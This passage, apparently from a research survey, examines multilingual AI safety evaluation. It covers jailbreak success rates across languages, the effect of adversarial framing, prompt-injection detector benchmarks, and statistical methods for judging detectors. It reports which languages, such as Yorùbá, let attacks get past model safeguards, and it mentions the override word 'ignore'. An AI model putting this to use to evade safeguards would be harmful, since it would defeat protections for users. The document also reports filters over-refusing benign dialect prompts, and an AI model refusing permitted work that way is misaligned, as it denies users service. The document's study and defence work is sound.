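Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has θ = 2, and prompts A and B both have α = 1 and β = 0. In Swahili, the model has δ = −0.5 and the language has γ = 0.3. The translator translated prompt A well (τ = 0) but got prompt B wrong (τ = 1.5).

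| Case | Value in the square brackets | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| English, A or B | 2 − 0 = 2 | 88% |
| Swahili, A | (2 − 0.5) − (0 + 0.3 + 0) = 1.2 | 77% |
| Swahili, B | (2 − 0.5) − (0 + 0.3 + 1.5) = −0.3 | 43% |

The raw average over the two prompts falls from 88% to 60%, and more than half of that fall comes from the one bad translation. The formula also shows why percentage-point gaps are hard to compare between models. If the model had θ = 4 and everything else stayed the same, its safe responses to prompt A would fall from 98% to 96%, a gap of 2 points instead of 11.

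The formula has no term for the translation or the judge. A single mistranslation shows up in τ, but if every translation softened the request slightly, the effect would appear in γ and look like a property of the language. A judge's errors in Swahili could affect γ, δ or τ. The method can therefore show whether a gap occurs in a model, a language or a prompt, but finding the cause requires further investigation.

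### Anchor prompts

The data alone can't separate γ from τ. If every prompt is one unit harder in Swahili, the formula fits equally well with γ = 1 and every τ at 0, or with γ = 0 and every τ at 1. The usual solution is to find anchor prompts, which are assumed to have the same meaning and difficulty in every language apart from the general shift, γ. If prompt A in the example is an anchor, γ is 0.8, because A is 0.8 units harder in Swahili for this model. Prompt B is 2.3 units harder, so its τ is 2.3 − 0.8 = 1.5.

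Zhang and colleagues chose their anchors from the 315 prompts of MultiJail. They excluded prompts that drew safe responses less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, which carry little information. For each remaining prompt, they calculated how much the results differed between English and each other language, and they kept the 40 prompts with the smallest average difference. They held τ close to zero for the anchors. For the other prompts, they used a method that shrinks τ towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

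Choosing anchors from the same data is somewhat circular, so they tested the procedure on simulated data with known answers. When half of the prompts had a real language-specific gap, split equally between the two directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When all the gaps went in the same direction, 60% were wrong, which is worse than picking at random. With gaps like those in their real results, 27% were wrong. The method is weakest when translation tends to shift prompts in one direction, which seems quite possible for a language that translators handle badly.

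Anchors also don't separate γ from δ. Adding 0.2 to both γ for Swahili and every model's δ leaves all predictions unchanged, so we need further assumptions to tell whether Swahili is "hard" or all the tested models are weak in it.

### When English has the worst score

The data consist of 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 judged. They come from 61 model configurations, each given 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages. The configurations cover only 16 models from five developers, most of them run at four settings for output randomness. These settings made little difference, so the sample is closer to 16 models than to 61.

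English had the most unsafe responses in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The same was true for six of the 16 base models. GPT models more often showed the expected pattern, with their worst results in Swahili or Javanese.

The reversal is large only for Grok. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was about 3% across all languages, so its worst language can't be much worse than the others. Grok's results for English and the three low-resource languages were as follows.

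| Language | Unsafe responses | Did not understand the prompt | Unsafe after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

The correction removes responses that show the model didn't understand the language, along with a few that the provider blocked. It hardly changes the result. The gap was largest in the versions of Grok that answer without reasoning first, which responded unsafely 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

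One possible explanation is that MultiJail's prompts were written in English and work best in their original wording. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar number of reversals on XSafety, where English was worst for 22 of 53 configurations even though most of the prompts started out in Chinese. Eight Grok configurations showed the reversal only on MultiJail, and eight GPT configurations showed it only on XSafety. So the reversal isn't peculiar to MultiJail, but which models show it does depend on the test.

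Changing the reference language had little effect on the count, which stayed between 19 and 22, but it had more effect on τ. When Zhang and colleagues listed the 100 largest prompt-specific gaps under two different reference languages, typically only about 55 were on both lists. A claim that a particular prompt is unusually hard in Javanese therefore needs a closer look at the prompt.

The formula can also predict whether a response will be safe. When it was fitted without any data for one language, it still distinguished safe from unsafe responses in that language with an average AUC of 0.875. Evidently the model and the prompt decide much of the outcome, and their effects carry over from one language to another. For a new family of models, the formula did slightly worse than a simple table of how often other models had responded safely to the same prompt in the same language (0.834 against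 0.863).

The same approach could work for guard models, with "correct" in place of "safe". AFRIGUARD would suit it, since many guards have labelled the same prompts in English and ten African languages. The analysis would have to treat harmful and benign prompts separately to catch guards that flag almost everything.

### How much bad translation explains

Automatic translation quality scores had a correlation of roughly −0.10 with τ, so they explained only about 1% of its variation (the square of the correlation).

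Poor translations are too rare to explain much of the variation across all prompts, but they can make results unreliable for the prompts they affect. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translated prompts and judged about 89% to be good. Prompts with poor translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. Six of the 50 most extreme gaps came with severe mistranslations, while about two would be expected by chance.

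In the worst case, a request about starting a car without its key was translated into Bengali as a question about warming the car up. The prompt's τ was 8.2, and GPT-5.2 labelled only 43% of the responses safe. Many of the "unsafe" responses were harmless if the models answered the question as translated. If they guessed the original meaning, the labels may be right, but the prompt is still not a fair test of safety in Bengali.

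The 1% may also be too low. The automatic scores agreed poorly with native speakers' ratings (the average correlation was 0.09 for Chinese and 0.29 for Bengali), and a noisy measure understates how much quality explains. Nobody rated the Swahili or Javanese prompts by hand, although these languages had the largest shares of prompts that were harder than the general shift would predict (34% and 44%, against 17% to 27% in the others).

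Some score gaps remain even with a perfect translation. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with an extreme τ and found cultural mismatches in 12, such as a reference to an American institution that means little in Thailand. The sample is too small to say how common this is.

Other problems come from the original prompts or the labels. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one from someone who wants to protect their credit card from criminals. Answering that prompt is not a safety failure in any language. The three language models used as judges also gave conflicting safe or unsafe labels to about 18% of the 100 cases with the most extreme gaps, compared with about 10% of the rest.

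### MultiJail on newer models

Lee and colleagues reran MultiJail on 13 models and collected 81,900 responses. The average unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. This 2.3-point gap is much smaller than the gap of about 9 points for GPT-4 in the original study.

Almost all of the remaining gap comes from three models. Llama 3.1 8B was 17.4 points less safe in the low-resource languages, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B was 9.4 points less safe and Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe. The average gap for the other ten was slightly below zero. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 had gaps within half a point of zero.

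Lee and colleagues describe the 13 models as releases from 2025 and 2026, but Llama 3.1 8B, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B and Gemma 2 9B are small models from 2024. They also write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within one point, although their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. The gap has largely closed for leading models, but it can still be large for small or older models, and it is also large for Mistral Large 3, which is neither.

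Their significance tests are less convincing than the sizes of the gaps. They report p = 0.24 for the overall gap of 2.3 points, which should be highly significant in a chi-squared test on this many responses. They also mark Qwen 3's gap of −1.5 points as significant but not Llama's gap of 17.4 points.

A gap of zero can also hide weaker safeguards if a model fails to understand some of the requests, as may have happened with GPT-3.5 on TukaBench.

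### A change of wording can reverse the result

The main experiment in ROK-FORTRESS shows how much the style of the prompts matters. Lee and colleagues started with 1,235 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. Of these, 565 mention no particular country, and the team translated them into Korean. They made four versions of each of the other 670, pairing English or Korean with an American or Korean setting. This separates the effect of the language from the effect of the local content, which a plain translation can't do.

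Each response's score was the share of harmful details from a checklist that it contained, weighted by severity. On prompts that mention no country, the average score was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and 12 of 14 models looked safer in Korean by this measure. Moving the scenario from the United States to Korea lowered the score by about another 4 points.

But the people who wrote the prompts had refined them in English by testing them on mostly American models. The effectiveness of such prompts can depend on details that are lost in translation. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the adversarial framing and asked for the same things in one or two plain sentences. The average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points.

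Some of that is unsurprising, because the models complied with only about 10% of the plain requests, which leaves less room for a difference. But the low compliance rate can't explain why the direction changed for some models. The five closed models were still safer in Korean, by 4.5 points, while the five open ones were now 6 points less safe in Korean. So the same open models can look safer or less safe in Korean depending on whether the prompts are adversarial or merely harmful.

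The models also refused more of the harmless requests in Korean, up to about twice as many, so part of their apparent safety came from a general tendency to refuse.

### Does this contradict the results for African languages?

TukaBench found that deflection more than tripled in African languages while refusals fell. This seems hard to reconcile with a language gap that has largely closed, but the studies differ in almost every respect.

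| | Zhang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues, MultiJail rerun | Akinode and colleagues, TukaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | Seven African languages, including Swahili |
| Models | 16, mostly the cheaper versions | 13, from small to frontier | 16, from older to frontier |
| Labels | Safe or unsafe, from a six-point scale | Unsafe rate | Jailbroken, refused or deflected |
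| Human check of the judge | 300 responses; native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, Google Translate for other languages | None described | 1,500 responses; three native speakers per language |

Swahili is the only low-resource language they share. It is also the easiest of TukaBench's languages for most models, so the clearest comparison is between Swahili and another language on the same prompts. The table shows the attack success rates that Akinode and colleagues report for direct translations of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts.

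| Model | English | Swahili | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 0% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 1% | 7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 10% | 5% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% | 8% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 11% | 58% |

For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, the Swahili column shows no meaningful gap, which agrees with the MultiJail rerun. A test limited to MultiJail's languages would miss the gap in Yorùbá. Claude Haiku 4.5 was unsafe at most 4.4% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' data, averaged over ten languages, but 58% of these prompts succeeded against it in Yorùbá. The exact figure is doubtful because GPT-4.1 produced the labels and native speakers often disagreed with it in Yorùbá, but a difference of 56 points is too large for labelling errors alone to explain.

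The results for DeepSeek-3.2 come closest to a real contradiction. It had no gap on MultiJail, but its rate on TukaBench rose from 0% in English to 8% in Swahili. The MultiJail figure is an average over three languages, so better results in Bengali or Javanese could hide a gap in Swahili.

The English reversal, on the other hand, appears in both places. Across all the TukaBench prompts compared, attacks on Grok-4 succeeded 23.1% of the time in English and 9.0% in the African languages, while its refusals rose from 72.1% to 78.7%. Misunderstanding alone therefore does not explain the drop. The result for Grok-4.3 is less clear, because the attack success rate fell by 6 points but refusals stayed level and deflections rose by 7 points.

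Differences in labelling explain much of the remaining disagreement. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, a response that avoids the harmful request and offers only general information counts as safe. TukaBench's judge could label the same response as deflected. The MultiJail analysis gives a separate score only to irrelevant, incoherent or missing responses, which made up 0.7% of the data. Zhang and colleagues' check for misunderstanding was also narrow, because it counted any response that engaged with the content as genuine. A model could therefore have a low unsafe rate on MultiJail and a high deflection rate on TukaBench while behaving the same way on both.

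The checks on the judges aren't equivalent either. GPT-5.2's ratings matched those of both human evaluators on all 30 Swahili responses checked. But the evaluators relied on Google Translate, like the annotators in the original MultiJail study, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement with native speakers would be.

The results conflict much less than the headlines suggest. Leading models now give harmful answers about as often in Swahili as in English. This finding doesn't extend to cheaper models or to languages such as Yorùbá, and it provides little evidence about whether a model understood the request.

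### Changing only the language

Demirkiran and Ernstberger control for most of these causes in LinguaGuardBench, their benchmark for agent guards. They change only the language of the user's request and keep the action and its label the same, so they can compare each guard's verdict with its verdict on the same action in English.

Comparing a guard's verdicts on each action before and after translation reveals changes that its overall blocking rate can miss. If translation makes the guard block 50 actions it used to allow and allow 50 it used to block, that rate stays the same even though 100 verdicts have changed.

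Some verdicts would change even without a translation, so the benchmark uses a change of spacing as a placebo. One guard changed 12.7% of its verdicts on the placebo alone. Without that control, a similar figure for a translation would have looked like a large language effect. After Demirkiran and Ernstberger subtract each guard's placebo rate, an effect remains on smaller guards, and it is larger for Amharic than for French. They also reword the requests in English to distinguish a change of language from a change of phrasing, and run the guards hosted by outside providers three times to measure random variation.

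The design still depends on accurate translations. None of the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on two language models and on translations back into English. If a translated request asks for something slightly different, an action that was safe may no longer be what the user wanted, which would make the old label wrong. The 1,220 actions also come from only 58 requests, so one bad translation can affect dozens of verdicts.

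A detector of harmful prompts is harder to test this way because the translated text is also the text the detector judges. The placebo and the repeated runs would work just as well, but a native speaker would have to confirm that each prompt's label is still correct after translation.

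## What can be concluded from a detector's score on one dataset?

A high score shows that a detector works on prompts like those in the test set, but it may do far worse on others. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, ran one detector on four benchmarks with false alarms held to about 1%. It caught between 78.5% and 91.9% of the attacks on one benchmark, depending on the language, and between 3.3% and 6.4% on another.

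The detector compares each incoming prompt with a "codebook" of 13,811 English attack prompts. Alanova and colleagues took these from a public collection of prompt injections and kept a prompt if at least one of two guard models confirmed that it was unsafe. A multilingual embedding model, BGE-M3, turns every prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists in any language. If f(x) is the list for prompt x, the score is the similarity to the closest codebook entry c:

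s(x) = max cos(f(x), f(c)), where the maximum runs over all entries c.

The detector flags a prompt x if its score s(x) reaches a threshold. It needs no training and no translation of the incoming prompt, so in principle it could run on Hausa prompts with only an English list of attacks. However, the tests covered only English and machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, none of which is low-resource on Joshi and colleagues' scale.

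| Benchmark | Unsafe prompts | AUC, English / translated | Caught at about 1% false alarms, English / translated | English at one fixed threshold, caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. prompt-injection-safety | Mostly injection and jailbreak templates | 0.83 / 0.77–0.81 | 25.6% / 20.1–22.8% | 98% / 80% |
| 2. safe-guard-prompt-injection | Mostly injection and jailbreak templates | 0.99 / 0.98–0.99 | 91.9% / 78.5–87.7% | 94% / 2% |
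| 3. JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 0.72 / 0.66–0.70 | 23.0% / 14.0–21.0% | 80% / 55% |
| 4. Aegis 2.0 | Many kinds of unsafe content | 0.62 / 0.60–0.63 | 3.3% / 4.5–6.4% | 29% / 12% |

The detection rate depends far more on the benchmark than on the language. Translating benchmark 2 lowers the rate by 4 to 13 points, while moving from benchmark 2 to benchmark 4 in English lowers it by 89 points.

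Much of the drop probably occurs because the codebook contains attack templates, while benchmarks 3 and 4 largely label harmful prompts, which need not resemble any template. JailbreakBench also pairs its harmful requests with benign ones on similar topics, which are hard to tell apart for a detector based on similarity of meaning. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the detector caught only about a quarter of the attacks in benchmark 1, which supplied the codebook.

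Even these detection rates somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because Alanova and colleagues set a separate threshold for each benchmark and language to keep the false positive rate near 1%. The English threshold was 0.68 on benchmark 2 and 0.805 on benchmark 4. An operator has to pick a threshold without knowing which benchmark the incoming prompts will resemble. The last column of the table seems to use a single threshold of about 0.66, and its false positive rate ranges from 2% to 80%.

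A larger codebook doesn't solve this. The score is a maximum, so adding entries can raise it but never lower it, for both safe and unsafe prompts. On benchmark 1, using the whole codebook instead of a quarter of it raised detection in English from 95% to 98% and false alarms from 63% to 80%.

The same caution applies to the study's most impressive figure, an average cut of 96.2% in successful jailbreaks on benchmark 1. In one Russian test, five attacks still succeeded, which was 62.5% of those that got past the filter. The filter therefore let through 8 of 500 attacks and blocked 98%. With its threshold set to give 1% false alarms, it catches about 22% of those attacks, so it must have run with a much lower threshold in this test. Even a threshold that catches only 82% of them flags 44% of safe prompts.

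The study also reports a second set of AUCs, which gives 0.85 to 0.88 for the translated versions of benchmark 2. These values don't fit the rest of the results. In one Russian version, the detector caught 93.1% of attacks with 4.6% false alarms. The AUC is the share of pairs of an attack and a safe prompt in which the attack scores higher, so here it must be at least 0.931 × 0.954, or about 0.89. The second set lists it as 0.854.

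### How much can 30 prompts show?

Chance can't explain a fall from 92% to 3%, but it can explain many of the smaller differences between detectors. Suppose a detector catches 29 of 30 attacks, or 97%. The Wilson interval gives a range of true detection rates that fit this result. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of attacks and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

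If a detector catches 29 of 30 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 83% to 99%. It could be missing about one attack in a hundred or as many as one in six.

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of 90% to 103%. The upper limit is impossible and the lower limit is too high. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated test sets of 3 to 100 items. It reports that on small sets only the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one contained the true value as often as they should.

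False alarms are even harder to measure on a small set. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 10% has a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of flagging none of 30 benign prompts. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, you need about 300 benign prompts with no false alarms.

Comparing two detectors takes more data than most people expect. Suppose one really catches 90% of attacks and the other 85%, and each runs on its own random sample. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, each sample needs about

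n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15] / (0.90 − 0.85)²

attacks, or roughly 685 once slightly more exact versions of the formula are taken into account. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this calculation automatically. Its documentation cites an earlier finding that ordinary test sets in language research are too small for many of the differences that papers report.

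Two detectors are easier to compare when both are run on the same attacks, because neither gets an easier set. If 7% of the attacks are caught only by the better detector and 2% only by the worse one, about 280 shared attacks are enough to tell them apart. Publishing the verdict on every prompt along with the average is therefore useful, because someone with a new detector could then make the paired comparison without rerunning the old one.

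All these calculations assume that the labels are correct, but LLM judges often get labels wrong in low-resource languages. The calculations also assume that future attacks will come from the same source as the test attacks, so no interval computed on benchmark 2 could have predicted the result on benchmark 4.

### Why 60 prompts in ten languages are not 600 tests

Translating 60 prompts into ten languages produces 600 results, but they are not independent, because a detector that misses an attack in Tamil is more likely to miss the same attack in Telugu. The test by Jiang and colleagues is built this way, so its translations show how the detector's performance varies across languages but add no new attacks.

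*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) estimates the standard error of a model's score on MGSM, a set of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. The standard error is 0.86 points if the 2,500 answers are treated as independent, but 1.62 points after accounting for the correlation between answers to different versions of the same question.

With m versions of each prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, n results are worth about

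n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. In Miller's example the divisor is 1.88², or about 3.5, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.28. At that rate, 600 results are worth about 170. If translation never changed the detector's verdict, ρ would be 1 and they would be worth only 60. Jailbreaks may behave differently from maths questions, so anyone running such a test should estimate ρ from their own results.

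Suppose a test has 30 attacks, each in ten languages, and the detector catches 290 of the 300 versions. The usual calculation gives an interval of 94% to 98% for the detection rate. Using the same divisor as in MGSM widens the interval to about 90% to 99%.

The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To avoid this with paraphrases of a question, it resamples whole questions instead of single versions, and the same method would work for translations.

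### What happens when attacks are rare?

Most test sets contain about as many attacks as benign prompts, but real traffic doesn't. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also wrongly flags 5% of benign inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 benign inputs. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%, compared with 95% on a balanced test set.

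In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Confirming such a rate takes more than 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

Real detectors show the same pattern. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879. When 2% of an agent's runs were under attack, only 7.6% of the detector's alarms were real, and when 0.1% were, only 0.4% of its alarms were real. *PromptShield* (2025), which presents a prompt injection detector, calls a false positive rate of 3% too high for practical use because few providers would accept wrongly blocking that much harmless traffic.

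Precision also depends on which benign inputs the test includes. The agent detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs but 38.7% of harmless runs chosen because they look suspicious. A false positive rate therefore means little unless the paper describes the benign inputs used to measure it.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found an even larger gap for English detectors of prompt injection. The best detector had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts. Even at that rate, if one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about 7% of its alarms would be real. But it flagged 31% of harmless prompts that mention security, instructions to chatbots or similar topics, which Shire and Kim took from public collections and chose to be difficult. The 31% therefore isn't an estimate for everyday traffic, but it shows that a detector with an F1 of 0.988 can still flag many harmless prompts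 of some kinds.

### What may a detector learn instead of the attack?

A detector can score highly by relying on any feature that happens to accompany attacks in its dataset, a problem called shortcut learning. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) looked for it in 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, using simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input.

When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the detector's AUC was 0.996 with Llama 3.1 8B. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165.

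Another classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only benign prompts, so identifying one of them also reveals whether the prompt is an attack. Fomin also examined the 50 most influential features in each of two models. Between 28% and 44% of them lost at least half their weight, or reversed direction, when a dataset was left out of training. But deleting these features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features took their place, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the whole gap.

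Two of Fomin's datasets are also used as benchmarks for the codebook method. When Fomin left the dataset behind benchmark 1 out of training, accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Leaving out the one behind benchmark 2 lowered accuracy only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Benchmark 2 seems to be easy for quite different detectors, so the codebook method's success there may be due as much to the benchmark as to the method.

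**Traces of translation.** Translated text differs from text that people write directly in a language, and software can learn the difference. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained on human translations into English that identified machine translations as translated 90% of the time, although its training data contained none. Simple classifiers can also identify the source language, according to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026).

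If a Yoruba dataset combined translated attacks with benign messages from Yoruba speakers, a detector could score well by flagging translations. Putting both through the same translator, as in SEALSBench, prevents this. But a high score on the translated data still doesn't show that the detector works on text people wrote in Yoruba, and translated test sets tend to be easier than native ones. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on translated data adapt to its quirks, which inflates their scores on benchmarks that share them. Muhtadi and Tazwar warn that this may have happened with their Bangla detector, but they didn't measure it.

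Attacks made from a few templates share phrases that real attackers may not use. Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 of 0.997 on template-made test items and 0.983 on items from real sources. The gap is small, but the detector was also trained on data from those real sources. MIPIAD's word-count detector probably benefited from templates too.

Many injections include an instruction to "ignore" earlier instructions. *InjecGuard* (2024) shows that some guard models learned to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of attack, so they flag harmless sentences that contain it. It also introduced NotInject, a set of benign prompts that each contain one, two or three such trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) later tested guard models on NotInject and found that Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.8% (2 of 113 prompts) with one trigger word to 10.6% (12 of 113) with three. Two other guard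 models had no false positives, so the shortcut is avoidable.

A detector that avoids false alarms on one test set may still raise them on another. Shire and Kim added harmless security-related prompts to the training data. This almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts that they had written themselves, but left many on prompts from public collections. A team that writes both the training examples and the test may conclude too early that it has solved the problem.

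**Script and spelling.** A detector may also recognize harm in only one written form of a language. *BanglaShield* (2026), a benchmark for Bangla prompts, gives an example of a harmful request that six models judged in two forms. All six flagged it in Bangla script, but five classified it as safe when it mixed Bangla with English. This single example shows that the failure occurs, but not how often.

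A detector can score well on one dataset by treating unusual writing as an attack. If the clean texts are carefully edited and the attacks swap letters, a rule that flags any misspelling will detect the attacks almost perfectly. The same cue can mislead people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports that readers suspected a computer of having altered 60% of attacked English texts, but also 21% of the originals, which would be their false positive rate as detectors.

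### Why everyday writing belongs among the benign inputs

Many speakers of low-resource languages make typos, use dialect, spell words in Latin letters or switch to English mid-sentence, and formal datasets leave this kind of writing out. Attackers may write the same way to confuse a detector. If only the attacks in a test set look like this, a detector can score well by flagging the way ordinary people write.

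Suppose a detector flags 2% of messages in standard spelling and 40% of those in a romanized or mixed form. A benign set with only standard spelling gives a false positive rate of 2%. If 30% of real messages are romanized or mixed, the true rate is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.4%.

Most of the people the detector wrongly blocks would be people who write informally, so papers should report the false positive rate for each form of writing as well as the average.

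*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which tested language models behind a safety filter, provides some evidence that this happens in Bangla. Three of the filtered systems refused 73.3% of the dialect prompts that they should have answered, and the filtered systems refused 43% to 47% of acceptable prompts in "noisy" Bangla. The groups of prompts appear to be small. A rate of 73.3% could be 11 prompts out of 15, which would give an interval of 48% to 89%, but even 48% is far too high for a usable product.

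A test with only attacks would make this filter look good, because refusing nearly everything in dialect also stops attacks in dialect. Benign examples are also needed to measure the effects of translation. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested guards for AI agents and found that, for guards with at least 12 billion parameters, the only significant effects of translating the request were on the false positive rate. Without benign actions in their test, they would have seen no significant effect on these larger guards.

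Benign examples should also differ from the attacks only in intent, as far as possible. BanglaShield makes some of its benign prompts from negative reviews on a shopping site. This is a sensible source of real Bangla, but if no harmful prompts come from such reviews, a detector could learn to recognize product complaints. *IndicJR* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for South Asian languages, instead puts harmless tasks inside attack wording. Its prompts come in native script, Latin letters and a mixture of the two. In a manual check of 100 responses to the harmless tasks, the main problem was unnecessary refusal.

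### What would support the usual claims?

The requirements below are rough minimums, and the examples cover only some of the datasets described so far.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What current datasets supply |
|---|---|---|
| "Detector A beats detector B" | Both run on the same attacks; a few hundred different ones for a gap of five points | AdvTS has 593 altered Tibetan texts over two tasks. Azime and colleagues provide about 500 unsafe test prompts per language. |
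| "False alarms are below 1%" | At least 300 varied benign prompts if none raises an alarm, and more otherwise | Akinode and colleagues provide 100 per language and Azime and colleagues about 500 for testing. SEALSBench has 18,846, all machine-translated. |
| "It works in this language" | Attacks and benign text by native speakers, with labels by people who read the language | Most sets consist largely of translations. LinguaSafe is partly native and includes Bengali and Malay. |
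| "It recognizes attacks, not translations or templates" | The same sources and translator for both classes, a word-count detector for comparison, and some native text | AFRIGUARD and SEALSBench treat both classes alike but consist of translations. MIPIAD has a word-count detector but no native attacks. |
| "It copes with everyday writing" | Benign typos, dialect, romanized and mixed text, with a separate false positive rate for each | BanglaVeilGuard covers several of these for Bangla, and IndicJR covers script in South Asian languages. TukaBench has mixed-language attacks but no benign equivalents. |
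| "It will catch new attacks" | Attacks that other people built in another way, with the threshold fixed beforehand | Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba have several sets, but their labels differ. |
| "It is ready for use" | A very low false positive rate on real traffic, and an estimate of how often attacks occur | None of the sets in this table measures how often attacks occur in real traffic. |

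## What would it take to reproduce a detector's result on other datasets?

Suppose a team reports that its detector catches 95% of harmful Swahili prompts and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. Other researchers can check this result in three different ways, though papers often call all three "reproduction".

Rerunning the same code on the same data can expose bugs, missing settings and lucky random seeds, but it provides no evidence of how the detector performs on other prompts. The result should be compared with the range of scores over several runs rather than the best score. MLJailDe's F1 of 0.985, for example, was the best of five runs, and a rerun that gives 0.97 would still agree with the study.

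A repeat uses new data that researchers make by following the original instructions. AFRIGUARD's test prompts are a little like this, because they use new scenarios but come from the same language model and translation service as the training prompts. A detector can pass a repeat by relying on quirks of the process that produced the data.

A cross-dataset test runs the detector, with its threshold fixed, on data that other people built using a different method. Passing is the best evidence, short of a trial on real traffic, that the detector will catch new attacks. Failure is harder to interpret, because the other team may have defined "attack" differently.

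### Cross-dataset tests so far

The most systematic tests use mostly English data, but their design doesn't depend on English. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports results for 12 combinations of a training dataset and a different test dataset. It compares a new method based on learned prototypes with one that trains an extra classifier. The new method was more accurate in eight combinations, and its average lead across all 12 was 1.6 percentage points. It led by 9.6 points in one combination and didn't lead in four, so a paper that tested only one combination could have found a large advantage or none.

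The new method lowered the mean false positive rate from 47% to 33% but raised the share of missed attacks from 17% to 26%. Its mean AUC was only about half a point higher, so it seems mostly to have traded false positives for missed attacks. It also still flags a third of benign prompts, which is far too many.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a simpler design, with one pool of training prompts and three fixed external test sets. One test set combines injections with benign prompts that contain typical attack words. Another has more ordinary benign prompts. A detector that does well only on the ordinary set is probably reacting to the attack words.

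*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter evaluation, Gate AI, which removes duplicates across datasets, sets a single threshold at a low false positive rate and leaves out one dataset at a time. This tests whether the threshold still works on the omitted dataset, which matters to an operator who can't choose a new threshold for every source of prompts.

### A protocol

The steps below combine these ideas with what the datasets for low-resource languages have got right or wrong.

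1. Write or collect the texts in the target language, benign ones included. Lemofouet and colleagues found that translation is still the main way to build safety datasets. One study in their review, on a content filter for Singapore, found that naively translated training data made the filter worse. Translated prompts can still be useful as a separate test set.

2. Split the data by source text. Every translation, paraphrase and altered copy of a prompt has to go in the same part. Tehabsim and colleagues also removed any overlap between the prompts that set their thresholds and those that tested the detector. They noticed that the prompts in one published set of jailbreaks all shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in their endings, so they built a version with 850 different requests.

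3. State the Unicode normalisation. A computer can store é as one code or as an e followed by an accent, and normalisation converts both to the same form. It doesn't solve everything. Swahili spells *ng'ombe* (cow) with an apostrophe, which can be straight or curly, and the standard forms keep these apart. For Tibetan, Cao and colleagues point out that Chinese national standards contain two different coded character sets. If an attack consists of look-alike characters, cleaning the text may remove the attack, so publish the raw files as well.

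4. Store the victim models. Cao and colleagues have published 12 of them, so anyone can check that an altered text still fools its victim. For commercial models, the next best thing is to store every response with the model's version, the date and the settings.

5. Release clean and attacked texts in pairs, with the failed attacks. For harmful prompts, which have no clean original, include benign prompts on the same subjects.

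6. Have native speakers label the texts in their own language, and report agreement before they discuss their differences. Azime and colleagues measured agreement in AFRIGUARD after some annotators had reviewed their labels, which can hide how unclear the prompts were at first.

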